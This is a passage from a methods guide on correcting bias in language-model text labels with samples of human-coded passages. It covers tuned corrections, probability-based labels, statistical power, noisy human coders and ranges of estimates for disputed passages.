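| Tuned correction | ±2.1 points | about 815 |

The tuned correction multiplies every model label by a weight between 0 and 1 before applying the formula. The proof still holds because the weighted labels also cancel out. A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight here is about 0.64.

With the best weight, the model's labels multiply the effective size of the human sample by about 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the human and model labels. Here r is 0.71, so the effective size about doubles. The other 9,600 model labels, which cost almost nothing, add as much precision as roughly 400 more human labels would.

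The simple correction can be less precise than using human labels alone. In the campaign groups, where the model makes more mistakes, the correction has a margin of ±4.4 points, compared with ±4.2 for the 200 human labels alone. Wang and Li found the same with three current models. They compared methods on news sentences, online comments and protest events, using human labels for samples of 100 to 450 texts. For the comments and protest events, the simple correction of ordinary labels had a larger typical error than human labels alone in all six comparisons.

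Their main proposal is to keep more of the model's answer by asking for a probability for every category instead of a single label, as they did with each model. If a model gives "present" a probability of 0.55 and the coders choose "absent", the difference is 0.55, whereas it would be 1 if the model had given only the label "present". The correction therefore adds less noise. The probabilities need not be accurate, because the human sample corrects them as it corrects labels, but they must contain some information that the label leaves out.

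Using probabilities reduced the typical error in all nine combinations of dataset and model, by 3% to 21% with the simple correction and by 1% to 4% with the learned one. The learned correction with probabilities was the most reliable method, with errors 8% to 21% lower than with human labels alone.

For the protest events, though, the uncorrected labels had a smaller typical error than any corrected version. The models' bias must have been small compared with the noise in 450 human labels. A researcher would not know this without human labels, and her usual confidence intervals would not account for any bias.

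She may also be able to allocate her human labels more efficiently. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a fixed budget for human labels between tasks, such as several concepts or survey questions. If the tasks are equally important and their labels cost the same, each should get labels in proportion to the square root of the variance that remains in its human answers after the tuned correction.

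In a survey of more than 2,000 people, difficulty ranged from 0.024 to 0.239 across 68 questions, so the hardest question should get about three times as many labels as the easiest. Researchers don't know the difficulties in advance, so the method estimates them as labels arrive. It needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than an equal split in simulations, but at most 4.5% fewer in the real survey. For the two groups here, the rule would assign 186 labels to governments and 214 to campaign groups, which is so close to an equal split that the method is hardly worth using.

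### Fewer false positives, more missed effects

A corrected estimate has a wider margin of error than the uncorrected one appears to have, so more real differences will go undetected. This table assumes 200 human labels per group. The first column of results uses the earlier case of a false gap, and the second assumes true shares of 10% and 15% with a specificity of 0.95 for both groups.

| Method | Chance of finding the false gap | Chance of finding the real gap |
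|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model labels | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Human labels alone | about 5% | 33% |
| Simple correction | about 5% | 52% |
| Tuned correction | about 5% | 62% |

The real gap shows up so easily in the uncorrected labels because almost any gap would, real or false. She would need about 310 human labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the real gap with the tuned correction.

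Baumann and colleagues found this trade-off in their data. When they replaced some model labels with human ones but made no statistical correction, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses without a real effect still came out significant. Confidence-driven inference, a correction that also uses the model's stated confidence to choose texts for human coding, reduced this to about 5% with only 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points.

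They go further and conclude that human labels alone usually work best. With 1,000 human labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. This conflicts with Ludwig and colleagues, who report that combining human and model labels is often more precise than using the validation sample alone. It also conflicts with the results for the learned correction in *Beyond Hard Labels*.

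The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. Baumann and colleagues counted significant and non-significant results, while the others measured the precision of estimates. Baumann and colleagues also allowed the human sample to include up to 70% of a dataset's texts. A sample that large will usually lead to the same conclusion as the full set of human labels, so the model's labels add little. They add more when only 400 of 10,000 passages have human labels. The researcher can calculate both estimates from the same sample and compare their margins of error, as long as she decides beforehand which is her main result.

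### When the human labels contain errors

The correction replaces the model's errors with those of the human coders. If the coders have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the corrected share will centre on 10.8% when the true share is 10%. If their specificity is 0.98 for governments but 0.95 for campaign groups, they will create a false gap of 2.7 points between the two, and correcting against their labels will not remove it.

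Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the method to this problem. Ordinary coders label a random sample of the texts, and an expert then reviews a random part of that sample. The method applies the correction twice, first using the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, and then using the results to correct the model's. The first step is:

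improved human label = predicted expert label + (reviewed / review probability) × (expert label − predicted expert label)

A statistical model makes the prediction from the coders' labels, the automated score and other information about the text. As before, the prediction can be wrong without biasing the result, because the expert's decisions correct for the error.

The expert can review a larger share of the disagreements than of the agreements, but every passage on which the coders agreed must have some chance of being reviewed. The researcher's two coders disagreed on 14 of the 400 passages. The expert could review all 14 and a random 100 of the other 386, with each of those 100 counting 3.86 times. If the expert reversed two of those 100 labels, that would suggest the coders shared about eight errors across the 386.

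In simulations and in tests on Wikipedia comments, this method's typical error was 10% to 17% lower than that from using only the expert-reviewed labels. The gain depends on the ordinary coders' labels containing useful information. The method also defines the right answer as the expert's decision, so it cannot correct a mistake in the codebook.

### When a passage has no single right label

All these corrections assume that each passage has one right label, even if it is hard to find. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends a range of results that does not need this assumption, because it uses disagreement between models to estimate how much ambiguity remains.

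In the simplest version of this idea, the researcher has several models label every passage and counts the passages they disagree on first as "absent" and then as "present".

| | Governments | Campaign groups |
|---|---|---|
| All models say "present" | 400 | 600 |
| Models disagree | 150 | 200 |
| Possible share of the 5,000 passages | 8% to 11% | 12% to 16% |

The gap is smallest when every disputed government passage counts as "present" and every disputed campaign passage as "absent", which gives 12% − 11% = 1 point. It is largest in the opposite case, at 16% − 8% = 8 points. Campaign groups therefore state the principle more often under any reading of the disputed passages. If another 60 government passages were disputed, the range would include zero and she could not draw that conclusion.

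The range allows for disputed labels but not for errors that all the models share. People will have coded some of the agreed passages in the blind sample, so she can use their codes to correct the agreed labels and keep the range for the disputed ones.
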